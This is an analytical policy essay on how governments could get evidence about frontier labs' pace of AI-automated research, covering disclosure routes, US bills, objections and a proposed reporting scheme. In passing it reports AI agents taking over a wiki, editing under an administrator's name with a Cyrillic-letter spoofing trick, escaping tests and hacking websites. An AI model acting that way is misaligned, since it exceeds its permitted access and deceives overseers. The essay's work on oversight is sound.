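| Resident evaluators | Much of what staff can see | The evaluators; the public gets an edited version | The lab, by refusing access or redacting |
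| Subpoena | Existing documents that the order identifies | The committee or agency that issued it | The committee's majority; a court |
| Whistleblowers | What one employee knows, including what the lab left out | Whoever the employee tells | The employee's fear of losing a job or being sued |

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows how much a lab can publish when it wants to. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, proposed encouraging labs to publish data on how far AI had automated their research, such as the ratio of their research spending on compute to that on labour. Suppose a lab spends $4 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on its researchers, a ratio of 2. If AI agents then take over much of the work, the lab might spend $9 billion on compute and $1.5 billion on researchers, a ratio of 6. Publishing the ratio would not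 reveal research ideas, but the ratio would also rise if chips became more expensive.

METR also wanted federal statistics on research automation, perhaps gathered by adding questions to the Census Bureau's surveys, one of which reaches tens of thousands of firms every two weeks. Economists would find these statistics useful, but the totals would not show what is happening at a handful of frontier labs.

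A lab that publishes voluntarily can also withhold information. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. From 26 May they made some edits under an administrator's name, and one trick was to replace a Latin "e" in an account name with a nearly identical Cyrillic letter. The incident became public in September, but Moody (2026) writes that OpenAI seems to have known about it many months earlier.

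Confidential reports can include figures that a lab would never publish. California and the EU already require some confidential reports, but neither clearly requires labs to report the pace of their research. METR's 2025 submission proposed that labs notify the government when training runs pass set thresholds. Labs had that duty until Trump revoked Biden's order less than two months before the submission. METR also suggested that neutral third parties check the industry's claims if the stakes became much higher.

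Outside evaluators who work inside a lab see the most. In October Anthropic gave a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

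OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and the safety group Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The episode shows how a lab can scale back a voluntary commitment within ten weeks without breaking a rule.

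### Subpoenas

In August, 51 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Such letters have no more legal force than Byrne's. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to testify or hand over documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper argues for this in *Subpoena Anthropic*.

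A subpoena works best when the people issuing it know which documents exist. METR has already identified much of what to request, in its assessment's table of important evidence that it could not discuss. A committee could subpoena the evidence in that table, along with the private version of Anthropic's August risk report. This is probably the quickest of the five routes for getting the evidence behind METR's estimate to people Anthropic did not choose.

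An order for documents is a poor way to follow progress from month to month. It can't make a lab measure something the lab has never measured. The lab may also go to court, and at METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would triple during a six-month dispute. A committee's chair or majority has to want the documents, and members who receive them might publish them.

Hearings are easier to arrange. METR's president told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed from AI systems (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Legislators can ask a witness questions that aren't answered in any written report. But an evaluator can't use a public hearing to reveal what a lab has redacted.

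### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal things that would not turn up in any request for documents, such as a test that managers decided not to run. California's SB 53 protects some of them by barring frontier developers from punishing or gagging an employee who reports a breach of that law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

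SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training pipelines and notices that AI agents now do most of that work may not qualify. The employee must also report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, so the law doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist, METR or Byrne's committee.

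For people following takeoff, the bigger problem is that faster research may not count as a reportable concern. A lab breaks no law by doubling its pace of research, and doing so is not by itself a specific danger. An employee would have a stronger case if the lab had publicly denied the doubling, since SB 53 forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk. Other California law protects workers more broadly when they report lawbreaking, but that doesn't help if what they want to report is legal.

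### Proposals in Washington

Congress could make several of these routes mandatory. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in force.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but the company could still use the model internally for months first. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most to narrow the gap between what labs and the government know, because it would place government evaluators inside the labs. It would also let the government require limits on how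 fast capabilities grow, and officials would have to measure that growth to enforce the limits.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes 23 smaller steps, chosen partly because they would still be useful if automated research turned out to matter little. It wants labs to publish more about trends and risks in automating their research, and Congress to require them to be transparent about how they manage those risks. It also proposes giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and letting it advise senior officials directly.

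IFP's report also shows why public test results aren't enough to establish whether AI progress is accelerating. According to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking, as of August, showed no recent acceleration. Policymakers who see only Epoch AI's results would have little reason to hurry.

### Would disclosure speed up rivals?

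Anthropic's objection is about safety as well as commercial interests. Publishing the details of its acceleration would bring takeoff closer if they helped other labs accelerate too. For example, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and a competitor would learn a lot from knowing what is not slowing Anthropic down.

The objection that disclosure would help competitors is strong for methods but much weaker for results. Competitors already know from METR that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, and they would not learn how to do the same from a more exact figure. Labs can also publish sensitive measurements when it suits them. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their loss records, Anthropic on 4 December, the day White turned down the committee.

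Secrets also lose value with time. By Epoch AI's figures, the best open-weight models are probably less than eight months behind the best closed ones, even counting models the labs have not released. Many of the details METR saw in October 2026 should therefore be of little use to competitors a year later. A redaction could expire after twelve months unless the lab showed that publication would still do harm. The evidence would come too late to guide decisions about the models it described, but outsiders could then check whether METR had judged it well.

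Cotra thinks rivals should learn more from one another about safety. Legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details in private, so researchers read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to see how they handle problems such as monitoring, but these rarely contain enough practical detail to copy. Cotra also wants scientists outside the companies to see the evidence, because they would suffer in a catastrophe but gain less than lab staff from faster progress. Safety knowledge will sometimes be hard to separate from knowledge that speeds up AI development, since a lab that learns to safely supervise AI systems that do research can also use more of them.

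The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would address the objection by having labs share their secrets. Under its *Plan A*, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together, and roughly anything that one AI researcher could see or run would be open to everyone. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes this openness as the plan's central mechanism, since it would let each side look at the other's research and propose banning whatever worried it. A lab that did this alone would give away its methods, so the idea depends on an agreement that doesn't exist.

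### Would governments leak or misuse the data?

Anyone who holds a lab's secrets becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

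METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system that a government office could copy. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

People can also carry information from one employer to another. In her letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah also raised the case of Matt Clifford, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what would prevent him from sharing commercially valuable information from ARIA's work. Labs could reasonably ask the same about an official who reads five companies' confidential figures and then joins one of them.

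Political misuse is harder to prevent than theft. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick (2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had told the government about it. The next day he highlighted an Axios report that Anthropic had asked a security expert to review the jailbreak, and that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". He concludes that this was the real reason the models were offline. The passages he quotes support the weaker claim that her involvement made an existing dispute worse.

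Even the weaker claim should worry a lab deciding how much to tell the Commerce Department, which issued the June order and also houses CAISI. CAISI's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. IFP says new policies should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, but its own plan to have CAISI advise senior officials directly carries some of that risk.

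But keeping officials ignorant would not have prevented the June order, because the government acted on a tip. With regular figures from every lab, officials would depend less on what one company's investors or rivals chose to tell them. The law could also let officials use the figures only to assess risk, and require that legislators of both parties receive the same figures, so that they would notice if the administration used them selectively.

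### Would labs stop looking for trouble?

A lab doesn't have to report an incident it never noticed, so a reporting duty can reward poor monitoring. Labs already face scrutiny for incidents they look for and find. Anthropic searched its old tests and disclosed that its models had broken into real websites, then faced questions from House Democrats and an investigation by the European Commission. IFP would avoid rules that systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies, and a duty that covers only the incidents a lab finds could have that effect.

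Labs that monitor more tend to find more incidents, which can make them look less safe. Reporting the amount of monitoring along with the incidents would remove much of this problem. Suppose one lab monitors a million agent runs and finds 20 incidents, while another monitors 10,000 and finds two. The second looks safer if officials see only the totals, but its incident rate is ten times as high. A regulator could also be lenient about incidents that a lab reports promptly and reserve penalties for labs that hide them or don't look. American aviation regulators have long done something similar, waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots promptly report.

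Thresholds create the same kind of incentive. If a lab takes on burdensome duties once its pace has doubled, it has a reason to prefer an estimate just below two. Nothing suggests that Anthropic understated its estimate in August, but as Brinsa showed, the public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", did not show how close the private estimate was. If a lab had to report its estimate and range whatever they were, it would gain less from an estimate that fell on one side of a threshold.

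### Can an evaluator be independent inside a lab?

METR depends on Anthropic mainly for permission, and much less for the free tokens that Bot Mutiny mentions. Anthropic can end METR's access and, according to EconoTimes, can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't depend operationally on the company they evaluate. That is hard to reconcile with a team that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. Britain's AISI has no financial tie to Anthropic, but Ruberry reported that the company released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI.

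METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic while depending on the company for access, which partly answers the concern about evaluators' independence. But a less stubborn evaluator could avoid disagreeing with a lab to keep its access, and readers would struggle to notice. A law guaranteeing access, like the one the SAFE AI draft envisages, would remove the lab's power to refuse it. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring yearly outside audits.

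Evaluators need more than independence to produce useful findings. Cotra warns that labs' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, so evaluators first need to produce better evidence. EconoTimes reported a related point from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### Could officials use the data?

Most legislatures have nobody who could interpret a lab's raw training logs. Congress had technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed the office in 1995 under Newt Gingrich. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants to rebuild that capacity. IFP also considers policymakers poorly equipped to measure, understand and forecast the pace of automated research.

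The main difficulty is recruitment rather than money. IFP's $84 million is more than eight times what Congress allotted to the American institute for 2024, but less than Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a day. METR's study took about half a year of one person's work, so repeating it every quarter at five labs would occupy only about eleven people. But they would need METR's skills, and the government would have to recruit them on government pay when the labs want them too.

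A government that can't recruit enough specialists can still ask for figures that non-specialists can understand, such as the date a lab's staff first used a model. A lab's estimate of its own pace of progress takes expertise to interpret, but officials could have an outside evaluator check it, and one office could do the analysis for several agencies.

### A useful report to government

The specification below covers results but not methods, which answers most of Anthropic's objection and keeps the report short enough for a small office to read.

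| Element | What the law would require | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | The lab's best estimate of its rate of progress against a fixed earlier period, with a range and the share it attributes to AI | "Not yet" can hide an estimate just below the threshold |
| Internal models | The date staff first used each model, and its scores on agreed tests | Officials learn of progress before release, without learning how the lab achieved it |
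| Resources | Compute for training, experiments, the lab's own AI agents and customers; research spending on compute and on staff | Satellite images can't show this, and METR expects the spending ratio to give early warning |
| Incidents | All serious unauthorised actions by AI, harmful or not, with the number of runs monitored | A lab gains nothing by looking less |
| Frequency | Figures every month, with a full explanation every quarter | Time horizons grow about 1.2-fold in a month at the present rate, and 1.8-fold in a quarter |
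| Recipient | CAISI, with copies to the leaders of both parties on one committee in each house of Congress; industry totals for the public | No single political office could bury the figures or use them unobserved |
| Verification | An evaluator that the government chooses and pays checks a sample against the lab's raw data; any employee may report errors to CAISI | The lab can't veto the evaluator, and SB 53 protects too few employees |
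| Protection of secrets | No code, weights or training methods; restricted access; a legal limit on use; publication of each lab's figures after a year | This limits what a thief or a rival could gain, and lets outsiders check the evaluators later |

Labs could still mislead, particularly in the estimate of their pace, which requires judgement even when everyone is honest. They would also complain about monthly filings, though they already collect most of the figures on compute, spending and models for their own use. The British government could ask for the same document, which would mean little extra work for the labs.

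Under these rules, officials would have had Anthropic's private estimate in August, about twelve weeks before METR's review made it public.
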